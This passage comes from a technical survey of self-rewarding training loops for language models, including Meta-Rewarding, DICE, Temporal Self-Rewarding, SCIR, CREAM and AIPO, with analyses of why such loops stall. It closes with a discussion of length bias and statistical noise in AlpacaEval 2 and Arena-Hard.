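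The low-scoring answers were necessary. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the SFT data, without any rejected answers. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. At least in this setting, the model could identify its good answers but did not gain from imitating them.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

In the original loop, the model's judging can improve only as a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) train this skill directly by having the model compare its own judgements. Each round uses 5,000 prompts, with seven answers per prompt and eleven judgements per answer. According to the 2024 preprint, eleven judgements worked best in early tests, and adding more did not improve the correlation with human judgements.

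For each prompt, the method takes the answer whose scores vary most. The model then compares judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and chooses the more accurate one. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns these choices into a score for each judgement, correcting for the model's tendency to favour one position. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these pairs together with pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues used both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and only pairs of answers in the last two.

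They also changed the pairing rule to control length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt. The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. With $\rho = 0.4$, the thresholds in the example are 4.13 and 3.87, so the pair becomes B over D instead of A over C. The chosen answer is now 400 characters shorter than the rejected one, where it was 1,700 characters longer before. In exchange, the margin falls from 1.33 to 0.67, so the label is less certain.

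The experiments start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning on the judging examples raises this to 25.5%. The comparison method is the original loop with the same form of length control.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control (%) | Meta-Rewarding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

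Most of the gain therefore comes without training on judgements. The meta-judge adds 4 points by the last round, but its lead after the third round was only 0.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the final scores are 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points. The two methods used different values of $\rho$ in the last round (0.4 and 0.1), but this probably doesn't explain the lead, because the simpler loop reached only 35.8% with $\rho = 0.3$.

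The evidence that the model became a better judge is mixed. Wu and colleagues had each model pick the best and worst of seven answers, then checked whether GPT-4 ranked the two in the same order. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding model on 61.6% of pairs and with the simpler loop's model on 54.9%. After four rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings of other answers rose from 62.8% to 66.6% in two rounds, then fell to 63.0%. Training on judgements may have produced better pairs early on, but it did not make the model a clearly better judge by the end.

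### DICE: the implicit reward as the judge

A model that has already been through DPO can also score answers by their implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this in place of the judging prompt. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers per prompt and scores each with

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

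where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference policy from its last round of DPO, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. The highest and lowest scores form the pair. Because these scores are not limited to a five-point scale, exact ties practically disappear, and with them the selection of prompts.

Suppose the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D are 3.0, 2.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Without a length penalty, the pair is again A over C. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, the scores become 0.6, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.5, and the pair is B over D. DICE sets the penalty $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same length on average. For one model, this reduced the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

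Each training set can also include pairs from the original preference data, so that the model doesn't rely entirely on an imperfect implicit reward. This is called experience replay. Measured by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the best share of old pairs was 50% for Zephyr, a Mistral 7B model, and 10% for a Llama 3 8B model, both trained with DPO.

| Training after the first DPO run | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
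|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Two more rounds on the old pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Two rounds with a judging prompt | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| One round of DICE | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

DICE clearly beats the judging prompt here. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model scores 39.1% with DICE and 28.0% with the judging prompt. But the comparison doesn't fully test the original loop, because neither model had trained on examples of judging. A third round of DICE lowered the AlpacaEval results for both models.

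The length penalty accounts for much of the gain. In the first round with Zephyr and no replay, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 18.9% with the penalty, but only to 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty reduced the result to 14.4%. The raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4% even without the penalty, so the implicit reward had some value by itself. Replay mattered less, with its best settings beating no replay by 1.8 points for Zephyr and 0.6 for Llama.

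The derivation of DPO suggests why the penalty matters so much. Suppose the first DPO run reached its exact optimum, $\pi_0 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Its implicit reward is then $r$, apart from a constant for each prompt. Maximising that reward again, with $\pi_0$ as the new reference policy, gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

This is the model the first run would have produced with half the value of $\beta$. In this ideal case, the second round only moves the model further in the direction of the old labels, except that the length penalty changes the direction. Real training differs because the first run stops short of the optimum and the new pairs have all-or-nothing labels, so the new answers can still help.

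### Pairs without any scoring

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, do without a judge. They ask the model for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, and label the first as chosen. In later rounds they raise the lower number so that the two answers become more alike. They also remove answers containing phrases such as "here is a 10-score answer". They don't use scores to select pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs depends on the number in the prompt.

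They developed this method after trying the self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B, where about 80% of answers to 60,000 prompts scored 4 out of 5. Starting from models already trained with SimPO on preference data, their method raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 25.9% for the base model and from 30.4% to 34.5% for the Instruct model. Their runs of the self-rewarding loop peaked at 20.8% and 27.9%. Keeping the lower number at 3 for all three rounds gave 23.7% for the base model, so the narrowing gap seems to help. Asking the SimPO model for a perfect answer gave 22.5%, so part of the gain is available without further training.

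### The cost of sampling and judging

Self-rewarding reduces the need for labels but can take a lot of computation. The table shows how many texts a model must write or read for each prompt. The last column gives the equivalent number of plain DPO runs over the resulting pairs, assuming that writing or scoring one text takes as much computation as one forward pass over an answer and that training on a pair takes six such passes.

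| Method | Answers written | Judgements written | Scoring passes | Plain DPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reward model, five answers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Meta-Rewarding, rounds 3 and 4 | 7 | 77 | 0 | 14 |
| Meta-Rewarding, rounds 1 and 2 | 7 | 77, plus up to 110 comparisons | 0 | up to 32 |
| DICE, without replay | 16 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Two prompts, no judge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

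Meta-Rewarding's 5,000 prompts therefore require 35,000 answers and up to 385,000 judgements in every round. The estimates for the judging methods are probably low, because the model must read the scoring rules and the answer before it writes a judgement. Generation is also slower than a forward pass over finished text, since the model produces one token at a time. Each prompt dropped because of a tie increases the average computation per remaining pair.

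### What can a model's own judgement add?

A model scores answers with the same parameters it uses to write them, so its scores can't supply facts it has never learned. They can still provide information that a single answer doesn't, because sampling is random and the model's answers vary. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of four and can recognise the failed attempt, training it to prefer a correct attempt over the failed one teaches it to solve the problem more reliably.

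The same process can reinforce an error. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in three answers and Canberra in the fourth. It will probably score Sydney higher, and DPO will then make the correct answer less likely. An external reward model that has learned the right answer would score Canberra higher. The original results fit this account, since the gains were small in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

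Despite their name, the loops also rely on outside judgements. In the original experiment, people wrote the scoring rules and ranked the answers used in the judging examples, another model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2's comparisons of checkpoints were used to decide when to stop training. DICE's implicit reward comes from UltraFeedback's labels, and the two-prompt method also starts from models trained on preference data. These methods usefully extend outside judgements to new answers, but they do not show that a model can improve without such judgements.

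Whether an external reward model would do better than the model's own scores depends on which one is used. When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with Starling-RM-34B's in the first round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect that the reward model favoured long answers. SPPO, an iterative method that trains the same Llama model with a different external reward model, reached 38.8%, close to Meta-Rewarding's final 39.4%.

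Chen and colleagues compared the scorers more directly, by checking their labels against GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward's labels matched GPT-4o's on 69.8% of pairs. A reward model trained on the same preference data matched on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs matched on 65.6%. The test favours the implicit reward, though, because the pairs came from a DICE training set, which DICE had built by choosing the best and worst answers according to its length-adjusted implicit reward. The pairs were therefore likely to be clear cases for that scorer, but not necessarily for the others. A random pair of answers to each prompt would be a fairer test.

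All these experiments use Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B models, and the November 2025 conference version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* still reports the Llama 3 8B results from the 2024 preprint. A stronger model may judge its own answers better, but it may also make fewer errors for the loop to correct. In 2026, the developers of LLM-jp-4 used their own model's answers but an outside judge.

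## Why do self-rewarding loops stall, and what has been tried against it?

Self-rewarding tends to bring its largest gains in the first rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the ordinary loop on two models. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 4.6 and 3.7 points in the first two rounds, then by 0.5 and 2.4 in the next two. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 8.4 points in the first round and less than 2 in the next three. Researchers have blamed chosen and rejected answers becoming more alike, an unreliable judge, and answers getting longer. These causes are hard to separate because similar answers are harder to judge.

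### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

In the ordinary self-rewarding loop, one model writes both answers of a pair, so as it improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round of the Llama run. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

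They argue that this similarity removes the training signal. The DPO gradient for a pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c-g_r)$, and they prove a bound on the bracket:

$$\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes between them. If the model represents two answers almost identically, they produce almost the same gradient. DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, so the resulting update is small. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ can't enlarge it because the weight never exceeds 1.

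The bound doesn't establish that loops stall for this reason. $C$ differs between pairs and could grow as the distance shrinks. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales gradients, so training can take normal-sized steps even when all gradients are small. And Llama's win rate still rose in the fourth round, despite the much smaller gap.

Similar answers may do more harm by making a judge's labels unreliable than by providing too little gradient. In *Just Say What You Want*, the model writes a deliberately good and a deliberately poor answer, so the labels come from the prompts rather than a judge. Results improved when the two answers became more alike in later rounds. If too little gradient were the main problem, that change should have hurt.

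Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap by taking answers from models at different stages of training. Each round uses 5,000 prompts:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven answers per prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
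4. If the current model scores one of the new answers above the chosen answer, the new one replaces it.
5. The current model, not the temporary one, trains on the revised pairs.

Suppose the current model's answers score between 3 and 4. The ordinary loop would pair a 4 with a 3, a margin of 1. If the initial model's answer scores 2 and the future model's scores 5, pairing those two increases the margin to 3.

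Each round of Wang and colleagues' method needs two DPO runs, so they compare two rounds of it with four of the ordinary loop. The table gives results after the last round, in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | LC: SFT | LC: ordinary loop | LC: Temporal | Arena-Hard: ordinary loop | Arena-Hard: Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
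| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 35.6 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 12.8 | 15.7 |

The gain is large for Qwen and the 8B Llama model, but small enough at 70B that sampling error could explain much of it. At 3B, neither loop improves the length-controlled win rate much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on ordinary self-rewarding working at least a little.

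Most of the benefit comes from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, the 8B Llama model reached 25.7% after four rounds, almost three quarters of the full method's gain over the ordinary loop. This simpler version beat the ordinary loop by only 1 point in the first round, when the current model is still the initial one. Its lead grew to 4 points in the second round and 7 in the third, which is expected if the benefit comes from using an older model.

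The comparison matches the number of DPO runs but not the number of sampled answers. Temporal Self-Rewarding generates and scores 21 answers per prompt in each round. If the ordinary loop samples seven per prompt, two rounds of Temporal Self-Rewarding require up to 50% more answers and judgements than four rounds of the ordinary loop.

### The judge is inconsistent

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways a model can judge its own responses (the judging prompt and the implicit reward) during three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral 7B. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as if each had chosen at random.

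The disagreement was almost as high on pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward should largely reproduce the training labels for those pairs, which came from the judging prompt one round earlier. If it does, the judging prompt now produces labels that contradict about half of the earlier ones.

When prompted to judge answers, this model seems to have done little better than chance. It chose the right answer in about 50% of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a verdict, compared with about 60% for the Instruct version of Mistral 7B. After three rounds of training on its labels, the length-controlled win rate was still 10.7%. Using the implicit reward as the judge instead raised it to 14.2%.

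Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the two judges to agree. For two unlabelled answers, each judge gives a probability that the first is better. The judging prompt's probability is averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. When one judge's confidence exceeds 0.7, the loss trains the other towards the same prediction. A further term rewards confident predictions, because otherwise both judges could agree by always giving 0.5. DPO then trains only on pairs where both judges prefer the same answer.

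Suppose the implicit reward gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better, and the judging prompt gives it 60%. The loss pulls the judging prompt's estimate towards 80%, and DPO uses the pair with the first answer as the chosen one. If the judging prompt gives 40% instead, the loss still pulls its estimate towards 80%, but DPO skips the pair until the two agree on which answer is better. Every pair that DPO uses has a positive implicit margin, so SCIR also filters in favour of easy pairs.

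After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% for Mistral 7B and from 22.1% to 35.0% for the Instruct version. The base version reached only 15.9% with an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, as the judge. But SCIR also included a length penalty and an adjusted reference policy, so the difference can't be attributed to agreement alone.

An ablation of the last round shows more clearly what each part contributes. Leaving out the agreement loss lowered the result from 24.9% to 22.7%, and using all pairs instead of only those with agreement lowered it to 22.4%. Removing any of the other parts lowered it by 1.1 to 1.5 points, about the sampling error of a single result. All these runs started from a model that had already gone through two rounds of the full method, so they probably understate the value of training for agreement from the beginning.

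Agreement is informative only if the judges make different mistakes. Two independent judges that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If one of them guesses at random, accuracy on the pairs they agree on stays at 60%. Training the judges to imitate each other makes their mistakes less independent, so agreement should gradually become weaker evidence. Over three rounds on the Instruct model, however, accuracy on the pairs the judges agreed on rose from round to round.

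*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge with its own earlier version. It scores answers with the implicit reward because small models often can't follow a judging prompt well. In each round, the current model and the previous one both rank the new answers, and the similarity of the two rankings gives a consistency rate $C$. The loss is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1-C$, so the developer doesn't have to guess the amount of smoothing. If $C$ is 0.8, a pair's weight at a margin of zero falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and training stops widening the margin at about 1.4. If $C$ is 0.5, training pulls every margin back towards zero.

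This loss comes from adding to DPO a penalty that pulls the preference probability towards 50%. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, $C$ is $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$, so it always lies between 0.5 and 1. CREAM reports better reward consistency and better alignment than ordinary self-rewarding.

However, consecutive models aren't independent judges, because the newer one learned from labels the older one helped produce. If both prefer long answers, their rankings match and CREAM trains on the biased labels at nearly full strength. The paper also proves that alternating between labelling and training converges, but the loop can still converge on poor answers.

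### Answers grow longer

An early comparison of self-generated and external preference pairs linked longer answers to the source of the pairs. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO on 60,000 pairs, changing one part of the data at a time. A separate reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers in every row except the first.

| Prompts | Answers | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Average length (characters) |
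|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, original labels | 20.4 | 16.5 | 1,664 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 16.4 | 1,623 |
| UltraFeedback | Self-generated | 23.7 | 25.2 | 2,198 |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | 26.0 | 28.2 | 2,130 |

Changing the labels made almost no difference. Switching to self-generated answers raised the raw win rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.9. The trained model's answers also became 35% longer, and further rounds made them longer still. PairRM did the judging, so this problem can evidently develop even when the model doesn't judge its own answers. Self-judging didn't help either. In a separate test, it led to a length-controlled win rate of 21.0%, compared with 23.9% when PairRM was the judge.

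Shen and colleagues hypothesize that similar pairs cause the lengthening. Chosen and rejected answers had a similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 in UltraFeedback. They suggest that forcing the model to separate such similar answers leads DPO to overestimate the gradient. Temporal Self-Rewarding attributes vanishing gradients to the same similarity. Similar pairs may be bad for training, as both papers claim, but their accounts of the gradient's size can't both be right.

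Their correction gives more influence to the reference policy. With $d_\theta$ and $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ again standing for the log-probability gaps under the trained model and the reference, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,d_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

At the start of a round the two gaps are equal, so the weight of a pair is $\sigma(\alpha\beta\,d_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.62 if the reference favours the chosen answer by 10 and at 0.38 if it favours the rejected answer by 10. The method therefore gives more weight to a pair when the reference policy and the reward model prefer the same answer. The full AIPO loss adds an SFT term on the chosen answer.

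AIPO's rule does the opposite of the correction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, which raises the weight of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Raising their weight makes sense if the labels are right, but AIPO's rule makes more sense when the labels come from a reward model comparing two similar answers and could easily be wrong.

The rule also discourages length indirectly. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so when the chosen answer is the longer one, the reference's gap tends to be lower and the pair gets less weight. The gap and the difference in length have a moderate correlation of −0.47.

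AIPO's lead over SPPO depends on the model. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, and its answers were slightly shorter (1,977 characters against 2,066). On Mistral 7B Instruct, AIPO led by only 1.1 points (29.6% against 28.5%), and its answers were longer (2,423 characters against 2,163). Shen and colleagues found that stronger base models generally had fewer problems with length.

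Later experiments confirm that a self-rewarding loop can stall without the raw win rate revealing it. Zhou and colleagues' round-by-round results for Mistral 7B Instruct show this divergence between raw win rate and actual improvement.

| Round | Judging prompt: LC (%) | Raw (%) | Length | SCIR: LC (%) | Raw (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.5 | 16.1 | 1,549 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 1,576 |
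| 1 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 1,916 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 2,122 |
| 2 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 2,446 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 2,004 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 2,871 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 2,161 |

With the judging prompt, the raw win rate rises in every round, but the length-controlled win rate falls after the first. By the end, answers are 85% longer and the length-controlled win rate is back near its starting point. SCIR penalises length in its labels from the second round, and its answers become slightly shorter in that round.

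Temporal Self-Rewarding doesn't prevent answers from growing longer. When an external 13B judge replaced the model's own scores, the raw win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.3% to 35.4% in the second round, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. The growth doesn't always continue, though. In the ordinary loop, with Llama 3.1 8B judging its own answers, length increased from 1,567 to 1,882 characters between the first and fourth rounds, with hardly any increase in the last.

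### What the theory explains

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why repeated rounds might succeed where a single round fails. In its loop, the reward for an answer is the answer's log-probability under the current model, $r_t = \log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, rather than a score from a judging prompt, so the answers the model is already most likely to write get the highest reward.

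With this reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective becomes

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{(\log \pi_t)/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round with $\beta = 1$ changes them to 66%, 24% and 11%, and a second round changes them to 87%, 11% and 2%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a single exact round would give the most likely answer a probability of more than 99%.

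A real update can fail because it learns from a limited number of sampled pairs. If a model's most probable answer to each prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 sampled pairs will contain such an answer about once. Fu and colleagues measure this difficulty by the average inverse probability of the top answer:

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

If the top answer has a probability of 50% on half of the prompts and 1% on the others, $\kappa_0$ is 51, and most of that comes from the prompts on which the model is unsure. An update fails if the updated model gives its own top answer a probability of 50% or less. In the worst case, the probability that one update fails is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of sampled pairs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from.

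Repeated rounds can help because each one samples from a more confident model, which makes the top answer easier to find. After $T$ rounds, the probability that the model gives its top answer at most $1-\delta$ is bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by

$$\frac{S + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad D_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between the top answer and the runner-up. Only the second term, $D_T$, depends on $\kappa_0$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, $D_T$ falls from 10 after one round to 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three. The first term, $S$, stays at 10.

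The bound supports a weaker claim than Fu and colleagues' conclusion that iteration turns an almost certain failure into a reliable process. Their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the second term can never exceed the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, however poor the starting model is. The dependence on the starting model fades with more rounds, but a weak starting model also lowers $c$, which raises the term that remains.

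The theory is also hard to apply to long chat answers, because it treats every exact wording as a separate answer. Shen and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −108 for self-generated chosen answers, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-47}$. Even if the most probable answer is far more likely than that, $c$ will be so small that the bound is of no practical use. The theory fits tasks with short answers better, where one answer can plausibly have a probability of 10% or more.

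The type of reward also matters. A loop that uses a judging prompt can correct the model's most common answer, because the prompt can score a rare answer above it, whereas a reward based on log-probability can only reinforce the most common answer. Fu and colleagues' guarantees cover the model's confidence but not the quality of its answers. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would therefore count as a success, even though it could no longer produce two different answers for a preference pair.

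When reinforcement learning uses a model's internal signals as the reward, that reward can keep rising as the model's answers get worse, so a developer needs an outside measure to decide when to stop. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems without showing it the solutions, rewarding answers that matched the majority answer among its own attempts. At first this worked as well as training on the correct solutions. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, which is similar to Fu and colleagues' reward, led to repetitive text. Training on at most 128 problems avoided the collapse, but training on 512 or more did not. He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods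 from their analysis, so these results don't show when a chat model with a judging prompt would collapse.

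## How much of a reported gain comes from the benchmark and its judge?

Most of the methods described so far are evaluated by their win rate on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. A higher win rate can mean that the answers are better, but it can also come from longer answers, chance, or a judge whose preferences match those in the training data.

### From a judge's preferences to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. For each one, the judge (GPT-4 Turbo) compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo itself, presented in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that ties with GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

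The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For each tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

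$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi$ is the judge's preference for length. The tanh flattens out, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the model's predictions with the length term set to zero.

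Suppose two models are equally good, with the other terms adding up to −1.1 on every prompt, and $\phi$ is 0.8.

| Answers compared with GPT-4 Turbo's | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter by half a standard deviation | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Longer by half a standard deviation | 32.5 | 25.0 |

A selection rule that only made the answers longer could therefore raise the raw win rate by 14 points and leave the corrected one unchanged.

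Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues say "tends to favor longer responses due to potential data bias", shows a milder version of this pattern. With plain DPO, Mistral's raw win rate is 2.6 points below its length-controlled win rate, and with Selective DPO it is 1.8 points above. This 4.4-point shift is about a quarter of Mistral's raw gain, and Llama's 3.1-point shift is about a third of its raw gain, so most of the improvement remains after controlling for length.

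Why the selection would favour length is less clear. The held-out scorers may learn that longer answers usually win, in which case pairs that follow this pattern get a low validation loss and stay in the data. But easy and hard pairs overlap heavily in length, so any such effect must be a small average shift.

### What the length correction misses

The correction makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. With it, GPT-4 Turbo scores 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed, a much narrower range than before. It also raises the correlation between AlpacaEval's model rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

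Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained to write answers of a requested length. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that range may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But a 6-point difference is more than many selection methods gain, so a paper should report average length even when it uses the length-controlled rate.

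The correction can also introduce errors. If a model's bad answers are all very short, the regression may attribute their poor results to length. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, the corrected score was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A penalty on the size of $\phi$ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%. This case is artificial, and they report that the penalty hardly affects ordinary models.

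### How Arena-Hard handles style

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge writes its own solution before it rates the two answers on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley-Terry model turns these into a win rate, and resampling the judgements repeatedly gives a confidence interval.

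The ordinary score has no correction for length. A separate style-controlled score comes from a Bradley-Terry model that also includes differences between answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. When Li, Chiang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for more detail, its ordinary score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7% to 39.8%.

Style control may sometimes overcorrect. Asking the same model for more formatting hardly changed its ordinary score (44.9%) but lowered its style-controlled score to 34.9%. The formatting instruction might have made the content worse, but then the formatting must have raised the judge's ratings enough to make up for it.

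*SimPO* warns that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because its evaluation has no length penalty. Gao and colleagues report only one Arena-Hard score for each model, without a style-controlled score, so their gain on that benchmark can't confirm that Selective DPO helps for reasons other than length.

### How large does a gain have to be?

Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different win rate. If every judgement were simply a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts would be

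$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 25% on 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points in each direction.

Graded judgements reduce the error a little, because a close call counts as about 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) lists an error of 1.0 points for plain DPO at a raw win rate of 12.5%, where the formula gives 1.2, and an error of 1.2 points for SimPO at 20.8%, where the formula gives 1.4. *ConfPO* (2025) lists errors of 1.5 to 1.7 points, close to what the formula gives. Some of its gains over SimPO are only 1 to 2 points.

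If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be $\sqrt2 \times 1.5 = 2.1$ points. But both models answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones. A paired comparison takes the difference on each prompt, which removes much of this shared variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results would produce this.

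By that rule, a difference on AlpacaEval 2 must reach about 3 points to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 4.2 points without pairing. Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests, so the rule is only approximate here. Readers usually can't calculate the paired error, because papers publish averages, not results for each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers report the paired differences and their errors.

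The table applies a paired error of 1.5 points to gains in length-controlled win rate.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit margins over random pairs (Qi and colleagues) | 0.9–1.3 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Separate target margins added to DPO (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0–2.8 | 0.7–1.9 |
| BeeS over all pairs, Llama models | 1.4–4.1 | 0.9–2.7 |
| Selective DPO over WPO | 1.8–2.7 | 1.2–1.8 |
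| SimPO over the best earlier method | 3.6–4.8 | 2.4–3.2 |
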